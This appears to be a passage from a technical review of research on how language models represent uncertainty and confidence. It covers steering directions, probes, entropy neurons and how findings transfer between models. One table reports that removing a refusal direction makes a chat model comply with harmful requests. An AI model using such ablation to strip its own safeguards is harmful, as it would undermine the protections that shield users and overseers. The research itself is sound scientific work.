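A model can also express confidence without giving a number, as in "maybe Bournemouth" or "I don't know". Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, had a larger language model score how much doubt each answer conveyed. They averaged the model's states at the end of the questions it answered with the most doubt, then subtracted the average for the questions it answered with the least.

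Ji and colleagues extracted directions for expressed uncertainty from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three sets of trivia questions. From the middle layers onwards, the directions from the three question sets were similar. Adding the direction made answers more doubtful, subtracting it made them more assertive, and a direction from one set also worked for questions from the others. Ji and colleagues conclude that a single linear feature governs expressed uncertainty. The steering results suggest that changing this feature is enough to change the uncertainty a model expresses, but they don't rule out the involvement of other features.

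How doubtful an answer sounded was only moderately related to semantic entropy. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation ranged from 0.59 on TriviaQA to 0.05 on PopQA. Ji and colleagues therefore treat a confidently worded answer with high semantic entropy as a likely hallucination, meaning a claim without support. To correct such answers, they add a multiple of the direction that depends on the gap between the two measures:

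α = semantic uncertainty − expressed uncertainty, limited to a range from 0 to a chosen maximum

Here semantic uncertainty is the semantic entropy, rescaled to be comparable with the doubt score. The correction reduced confident wrong answers by about 30% on average. The table gives shares of all questions in per cent, averaged over the three question sets, before and after the correction:

| Model | Confident and wrong | All wrong answers | Correct | Refusals |
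|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 percentage points. Wrong answers overall fell by 6.7 points, and the other 3.4 points are answers that were still wrong but now hedged. The share of correct answers also fell, so the improvement comes from the model refusing and hedging more.

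Ji and colleagues also applied random vectors of the same strength to the same answers in Llama-3.1-8B. On TriviaQA, the random vectors lowered the rate of confident wrong answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the uncertainty direction lowered it to 19.0%. Random vectors achieved about three quarters of the uncertainty direction's reduction on TriviaQA, compared with 36% on NQ-Open and 40% on PopQA. The uncertainty direction has a specific effect, but part of the improvement would come from disturbing the model in almost any direction.

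The correction also needs a separate estimate of semantic entropy, from either sampled answers or a probe, because the direction controls how much doubt the model expresses but doesn't determine how much is appropriate.

### An accuracy direction and a confidence direction

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked whether models represent their accuracy and their stated confidence along the same direction. They studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, prompting each separately to solve a problem and to rate its confidence without solving the problem.

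To find the accuracy direction, they trained a ridge regression on the state at the end of the solving prompt to predict the share of correct answers in 50 attempts at the same problem. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the projection on this direction correlated with that share at 0.80. A second regression predicted the confidence the model stated under the rating prompt. The cosine between the two weight vectors was below 0.04 in every layer, so the two directions were nearly orthogonal.

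Miao and Ungar interpret this as a failure to read out information that the model has. But projections onto perpendicular directions can be closely correlated. Suppose the first entry of a two-entry state tracks the chance of being correct and the second tracks the confidence the model will state. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but if the states for four questions are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), the two projections are equal for every question. The angle between two directions therefore does not show whether a model's stated confidence follows its accuracy.

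An appendix provides better evidence. Miao and Ungar extracted ten directions each for accuracy and confidence. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence regression with 96 to 99% of its R², and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy regression with 72 to 96%. They also searched for the combinations of five accuracy readings and five confidence readings that correlated most strongly, and the highest correlation in any layer was 0.40. The two signals are therefore mostly, but not entirely, separate in this model.

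The angle also depends on the method and prompt used to find the directions. When Miao and Ungar used differences of means under the rating prompt, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions rose to 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Under a joint prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63, or about 129 degrees.

They call the reversal a "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging confidence. However, their joint prompt template asks for the rating before the solution, and they write that they always take activations from the end of the prompt. At that point, the model has not yet written any reasoning. The reversal may instead occur because the prompt describes a different task.

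This result may be compatible with Gemma's stored evaluation, because Gemma rated an answer that was already in the prompt, while these models rated their chance of solving a problem they had not yet attempted. The accuracy regression used the state before any answer, so it can predict how often the model succeeds at a given question but not which attempts fail.

To build a vector that steers stated confidence, Miao and Ungar gave the model each question with 11 different instructions about how confident to be. One instruction was to assume it is probably wrong and give most problems a score below 20. For each question, they subtracted the average state of low-confidence replies from that of high-confidence replies. This cancels the question's difficulty and topic, but not the difference between the instructions, so the vector may partly represent an instruction to give a low number.

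The vector controls the confidence the model states. In Mistral-7B, average stated confidence on mathematics problems was 64.7% without steering, and went from 23.1% to 99.0% as the steering strength increased from −0.75 to 0.75. This steering is strong, since a strength of 0.75 adds a vector three quarters as long as the average state, while the vectors in Gemma were at most 15% as long.

Their correction combines the two directions. The accuracy regression first estimates the chance of success on a question. A curve fitted on other questions then gives the steering strength that should make the model state that number. The expected calibration error on the mathematics problems, in percentage points, changed as follows:

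| Model | Stated confidence | After steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

The paper describes these as improvements of 4 to 7 times, although the values in its table range from 3.4 to 10.6. The correction works, but it does not show that the model has learned to use its own accuracy signal, because an external regression supplies the right number and steering makes the model output it. Printing the regression's estimate next to the answer would be simpler, but the main results do not include that comparison.

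### A broader signal of being on the right track

Confidence directions may be part of something more general. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction that tracks how likely a model's current approach is to achieve its goal. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where the value of a state is the total reward expected from that state onward.

The axis for Qwen3-8B was built from 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash. The player receives only +1 or −1 as feedback and eventually works out the rule. The axis is computed from the first paragraph after the player does so. It is the average state of the tokens after the point where the text meets the criterion, minus the average for the tokens before that point.

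The axis separated the two groups of tokens with an AUROC above 0.95 on criteria that the authors had left out of its construction. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the tokens after the criterion always come later in the paragraph, and a direction that tracks position could also do well. The results outside the game are more informative:

- After Qwen had attempted a competition mathematics problem, the authors asked whether it thought its answer was correct. The projection on the axis was higher for "yes" than for "no", and the pattern reversed when the question was whether the answer was incorrect. The projection just before the reply also separated confident from unconfident cases, with an AUROC above 0.75.
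- The projection was lower in solutions where the model changed course, with phrases such as "Wait", and it dropped just before the change.
- Pushing the state up along the axis made the model more likely to predict success and less likely to backtrack. It also shortened code solutions and reduced their comments. Pushing it down had the opposite effects.

The reversal when the question asks about an incorrect answer rules out a direction that merely promotes the word "yes". The results for code fit less well with the idea that the direction measures expected success. Correct solutions had higher projections than faulty ones, but replacing variable names with single letters, which makes code harder to read but not wrong, lowered the projection more than introducing real bugs did. The direction may partly track how tidy or familiar the text is.

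Jiang and colleagues also trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". The share of trials in which the preferred word had the highest projection among the options rose from 21% to 36.2%. When they told these models to use their word in variable names, the models wrote code with fewer comments. An arbitrary word has no bearing on whether code is correct, so the axis also seems to respond to whatever training has rewarded.

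The authors suggest that the directions found by Ji and colleagues, and by Kumaran and colleagues in Gemma, could be components of this axis. The main experiments do not measure the overlap, and the Gemma directions cannot be compared with Qwen's by cosine because the models are different. The suggestion is plausible because the axis and these directions all affect stated confidence, but that is weak evidence that they carry the same signal.

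### Separating confidence from its neighbours

A direction that changes stated confidence could represent confidence itself, a hedging style, the difficulty of the question or the expected chance of success. In ordinary data these vary together. Hard questions lead to more errors, more cautious wording and lower expectations. Separating them requires examples in which one changes while the others stay the same:

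| Alternative explanation | What to change | What to keep fixed | Expected result for a confidence direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging style | Instructions to sound cautious or assertive | Question and answer | The projection stays the same while the wording changes |
| Difficulty | The proposed answer, one the model accepts or one it rejects | Question | The projection is higher for the answer the model accepts |
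| Expected success | The chance of achieving the goal | How sure the model is of its judgement | The projection stays the same |
| Token probability | Stated confidence | Log-probabilities of the answer | The projection still follows stated confidence |

Expected success is the hardest to separate from confidence, because success on a question usually means answering it correctly. The two can differ in games, such as when a model is certain that a chess position is lost and so expects to lose. Its activations should then have a high projection onto a confidence direction and a low one onto a value axis.

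The Gemma set-up is well suited to testing difficulty and style. The prompt supplies the answer, so a researcher can show the model two answers to one question and compare the states at the line break. Kumaran and colleagues did not test instructions to respond confidently or uncertainly, but they name this as a next step. If such instructions change the state at the line break, they affect the model's evaluation of the answer. If they change only the state at the final colon, they affect only how the model reports that evaluation.

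## How far the findings carry across model sizes and families

Most studies of uncertainty directions cover between one and five open-weight models. The claim that a finding generalises can mean four different things, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Tested for uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|
| The same method finds something in another model | A search or probe that succeeds there | Yes, for entropy neurons in six model families and for probes in many models |
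| The same mechanism explains it | Interventions with similar results in both models | Yes, for entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters |
| A probe works on new data in the same model | Its score on a dataset left out of training | Yes, with mixed results |
| A direction from one model works in another | Reading or steering the second model with it | Only for truthfulness and refusal, between versions of the same model |

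Finding candidate neurons in another model is the weakest evidence that a finding carries over, because a search for the ten neurons with the lowest LogitVar returns ten neurons from any model, whether or not they regulate its entropy.

### Entropy neurons in different families

Stolfo and colleagues ablated final-layer neurons in models from five families. In every model, some neurons wrote mostly into the bottom singular directions of the unembedding matrix. But the share of their effect that passed through the final normalisation, 1 − DE/TE, differed a great deal:

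| Model | Parameters | Final normalisation | Share through normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | LayerNorm | about 80% |
| Pythia 410M | 410 million | LayerNorm | 30–40% |
| Pythia 1B | 1 billion | LayerNorm | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | RMSNorm | 30–40% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | LayerNorm | about 80% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 7 billion | RMSNorm | about 80% |

The share does not consistently rise or fall with model size. It is the same in the smallest and largest models, and Phi-2's is about twice Gemma 2B's, though Gemma 2B is not much smaller. Normalisation type doesn't explain the difference either, since some models with LayerNorm have high shares and others have low ones, and the same is true of models with RMSNorm.

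The percentages are approximate. Stolfo and colleagues give the Pythia and Gemma shares as 30–40% in one appendix and around 40% in another. They also used less text for the larger models, 7,680 tokens for LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B compared with 25,600 for GPT-2 Small. Still, the gap between 80% and 40% is too large for rounding to explain.

A share of 35% means that freezing the normalisation divisor would leave 65% of the neuron's effect on the loss. The candidates in Pythia and Gemma therefore act mainly by changing the logits directly. One possible reason is that the null space in these models is defined by a fixed 1% cutoff and may include directions that still affect the logits.

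Some of the entropy neurons' behaviour carries over from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA2 7B. In both models, their activations changed more than those of almost any other final-layer neurons when text repeated.

The strongest test of the mechanism, removing normalisation, covers only the GPT-2 family. Baroni and colleagues removed it from models up to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and ablated entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. After they ablated the top three, the entropies with and without normalisation matched, but the losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2%. They use this difference as part of their evidence that the overconfidence without normalisation has other causes too.

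### Dropout and the null space

Dropout, the random zeroing of activations during training, could affect entropy neurons. Because any entry may be zeroed, dropout can favor storing the same information in several places. Suppose two entries of the residual stream always hold the same number s, and the unembedding matrix gives both the same weight w for a given token. Together they contribute ws + ws to the token's logit. Adding 1 to the first entry and subtracting 1 from the second changes the logit by w − w = 0. If the two weights are equal for every token, the direction (1, −1)/√2 has no direct effect on any logit, and an entropy neuron can write along it.

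Stolfo and colleagues tested this idea on two versions of Pythia 160M that were identical except for dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout generally had lower singular values in its unembedding matrix, and the difference was largest for about the ten smallest values. This matters because uniformly shrinking the matrix would lower its singular values without making its null space more distinct.

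The result supports a link between dropout and a more pronounced null space. The paper infers that entropy neurons are more common in models trained with dropout, but allows that they may exist in models trained without it. It did not test this, since it compared only the unembedding matrices of the two models and did not look for entropy neurons in either model or ablate any.

A single pair of models also can't show how much the smallest singular values vary between training runs with the same settings. It can't explain the differences between families either, because families also differ in training data, vocabulary and architecture. A better test would be to train several models with dropout and several without, each from a different random starting point, and compare how much of their entropy neurons' effect passes through normalisation.

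### Recurrence across random seeds

The smallest difference between two models is the random seed, which determines the initial weights. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the same neurons appear across seeds, using five GPT-2 Small and five GPT-2 Medium models. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four models of the same size.

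With thousands of neurons to choose from, the best match can look good by chance. The authors therefore repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random combinations of them. These combinations carry much the same information, but no longer in individual neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is

excess_i = average over the other models of (best r with a neuron − best r with a random combination)

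where r is the correlation between two sets of activations. If a neuron's best matches average 0.80 and its best matches among the random combinations average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this number was above 0.5.

By this standard, 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 Small were universal, compared with 1.23% in GPT-2 Medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The authors suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but they leave the question open. Pythia-160M doesn't fit this explanation well because it is close in size to GPT-2 Small but has about the same share of universal neurons as GPT-2 Medium.

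Neurons with a close match in one seed usually had one in the others too. For universal neurons, the correlation with the best match was on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths in the network.

These percentages do not measure how reliably entropy neurons recur. The method compares the inputs that activate two neurons, but an entropy neuron is defined by its effect on the output. Two neurons could both flatten the output distribution but respond to different texts, and their activations would then correlate weakly. Gurnee and colleagues showed their entropy-neuron interventions for only one seed of each size. OpenAI's original GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium also contain candidates, so such neurons have appeared in at least four separately trained GPT-2 models. Running the search and the ablations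 on all ten seeds would test directly how reliably they recur.

### Entropy neurons after post-training

Developers turn a base model into a chat model by post-training it, typically first on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preferences between answers. Post-training often makes models more overconfident, possibly by changing their entropy neurons. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for such a change by comparing base models with their post-trained versions.

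In each model, they took the quarter of final-layer neurons with the largest output norms and selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar. They then counted how many of the ten were the same before and after post-training:

| Base model | Post-trained version | Neurons in common (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | 8 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | 8 |
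| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Instruct | 9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Instruct | 9 |

Two random selections of ten neurons from thousands would rarely share even one. For the neurons in both lists, the ratio of output norm to the logarithm of LogitVar changed on average by less than 1% of the typical ratio in four of the five pairs, and by about 2% in Llama-2-7B.

Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the differences in confidence between base and post-trained models. They show that the neurons' output weights persist through post-training, but this is not enough to support the conclusion, because what a neuron writes also depends on its activation, which they did not measure.

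In the earlier three-token example, doubling the length of a write from 5 to 10 raised the entropy from 0.51 to 0.66 nats. Post-training changes the earlier layers that determine a neuron's activation, so it could have the same effect by doubling that activation, without changing the neuron's output weights.

The search may also have missed relevant neurons, since Tighidet and colleagues found that the candidates in the closely related Llama-3-8B had unusually small norms. The study did not measure how confident these particular models were, so it did not establish a difference in confidence that the neurons could explain. Ablating the shared neurons in both versions on the same text and comparing the changes in entropy would test the conclusion.

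### Probes on new data

Miao and colleagues tested how well CORAL, their correction to the answer probabilities, transfers between sets of multiple-choice questions. They trained a probe on questions from two benchmarks, RACE and CommonsenseQA, and applied it without retraining to four others: ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA (science), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and Math-MC (mathematics). The average gains in accuracy over the uncorrected model, in percentage points, were:

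| Model | New questions from the two training benchmarks | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 9.5 | 8.4 |

The gains were about as large on the new benchmarks as on the old ones. The paper's 14% figure for the new benchmarks is a relative improvement, or about 7.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 13 to 16 points on OpenBookQA but by only 1 to 4 on Math-MC.

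Good results on the training benchmarks do not guarantee transfer. The authors also tested CCPS, an earlier method that slightly disturbs the hidden state and uses its stability to predict whether an answer is correct. The average expected calibration errors for Mistral-7B-Instruct, in percentage points, were:

| Correction | Two training benchmarks | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 18.3 |
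| CCPS | 5.7 | 25.7 |
| CORAL | 5.9 | 5.2 |

CCPS was slightly better calibrated than CORAL on the training benchmarks, but on the others its calibration was worse than with no correction. Although CORAL was more accurate than CCPS on the training benchmarks, the calibration errors there did not indicate that CCPS would do so badly elsewhere. Miao and colleagues ran CCPS as a baseline for their own method, so a version tuned by its developers might transfer better.

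Probes on reasoning models have transferred less well to new benchmarks. In the tests by Braun and colleagues, the average AUROC of logistic regression fell from 0.79 to 0.64, while the mathematics probe that Sarfati and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B still reached 0.894 on problems from new competitions. That probe may have transferred better because a change of competition is a smaller shift than a change from trivia to olympiad mathematics.

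CORAL's better transfer could have several causes. It trained on about 8,000 questions from two benchmarks, whereas Braun and colleagues used 256 answers from one. Its task was also multiple choice, while the reasoning models wrote their own answers. The studies also report different measures, with the CORAL paper giving accuracy and calibration after correction rather than AUROC.

Comparing scores across papers is risky even when the papers use the same measure. Liang and colleagues point out that some papers grade answers by exact match and others by meaning, yet researchers compare the results as though the labels were the same. So if AUROC is lower in one paper than in another, the cause may be the grading rather than the model.

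### From one model to another

CORAL succeeded in three models but trained a separate probe for each, so its success does not show that the models share a correctness direction. For each model they studied, Eusebi and colleagues also fitted a new trajectory probe, and Braun and colleagues computed new U-Space directions.

A direction can't simply be copied between independently trained models. Their residual streams may have different numbers of dimensions, and even if the numbers match, the same coordinate may represent different things in each model. Suppose model A stores confidence in the first of two coordinates and model B stores it in the second. Their confidence directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine similarity of zero even though both represent confidence.

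To transfer a direction, one could run both models on the same texts and fit a matrix M that predicts B's states from A's:

h_B ≈ M h_A

For a probe w from model B, it follows that

w · h_B ≈ w · (M h_A) = (Mᵀw) · h_A

If a matrix M maps model A's activations to model B's, a probe w for model B corresponds to Mᵀw in model A. A steering vector v from model A becomes Mv in model B, so reading and steering need different conversions. The texts used to fit M should have no confidence labels. Otherwise, fitting M could produce a new probe for the other model, and good performance would not show that the original direction had transferred.

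Transfer is easier between a base model and its post-trained versions, because post-training starts from the base model's weights and largely preserves its coordinates. Du and colleagues tested two differences of means this way: a truthfulness direction, from true and false statements, and a refusal direction, from harmful and harmless requests. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own directions with those of its base model:

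| Test on the Instruct model | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities classified correctly | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Statements about general facts classified correctly | 82.5% | 80.9% |
| Harmless requests refused after adding the refusal direction | 100% | 8% |
| Harmful requests refused after removing the refusal direction | 1% | 95% |

In the Instruct model, the base model's truthfulness direction worked as well as the Instruct model's own, both for classifying statements and for steering True or False answers, but the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect.

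The paper reports that refusal directions also failed to transfer in two other models, but its figures for one of them, Qwen-1.5-0.5B-Chat, are mixed. Removing the base model's direction from the chat model cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the chat model's own direction.

Nobody in this line of work has run the equivalent test for uncertainty, and the results for truthfulness and refusal suggest different predictions. A direction that predicts errors may survive post-training as the truthfulness direction does, since base models already distinguish true statements from false ones. The direction behind stated confidence may behave more like refusal, because models learn to report confidence on request largely in post-training. One could test both predictions by training the probes on a base model and applying them unchanged to its chat version.

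### The largest models tested

Research on entropy neurons has stayed with small models, while researchers have applied probes and steering to much larger ones:

| Method | Largest model | Parameters | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for entropy neurons from weights | Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | Tighidet and colleagues; Du and colleagues |
| Ablation of entropy neurons | Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | Tighidet and colleagues |
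| Share of effect through normalisation | LLaMA2 7B | 7 billion | Stolfo and colleagues |
| Token frequency neurons | Pythia 1B | 1 billion | Stolfo and colleagues |
| Calibration direction in the last layers | Llama-3-8B (no consistent benefit) | 8 billion | Joshi and colleagues |
| Correctness probe on hidden states | GLM-4.5-Air | 106 billion | Sarfati and colleagues |
| Trajectory probe | Largest of nine models | 72 billion | Eusebi and colleagues |
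| Directions from doubt words | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | Braun and colleagues |
| Steering of expressed doubt | Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | Ji and colleagues |
| Steering of stated confidence | Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | Kumaran and colleagues |

Kumaran and colleagues also replicated their work on stated confidence in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral 24B.

Ji and colleagues tested their correction on two sizes of Llama-3.1. It reduced confident wrong answers by 31% in the 8B model and by 21% in the 70B model. Two sizes are too few to show whether the effect weakens steadily as models grow.

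GLM-4.5-Air is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many MLPs, called experts, replace a single MLP layer, and a small network called a router sends each token to a few of them. Only about 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters are active for each token. The probe's success on GLM-4.5-Air shows that a probe can also read correctness from the residual stream of a mixture-of-experts model.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each neuron in the last layer belongs to one expert and writes nothing when the router selects others, so a search for entropy neurons would have to cover every expert. Mean ablation would also require deciding whether the average activation should include tokens that never reached that expert. The choice of experts could itself affect confidence if some of them write more into the null space than others.

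All these methods need a model's weights or activations. Developers of closed frontier models release neither, and none of these results come from such a model.
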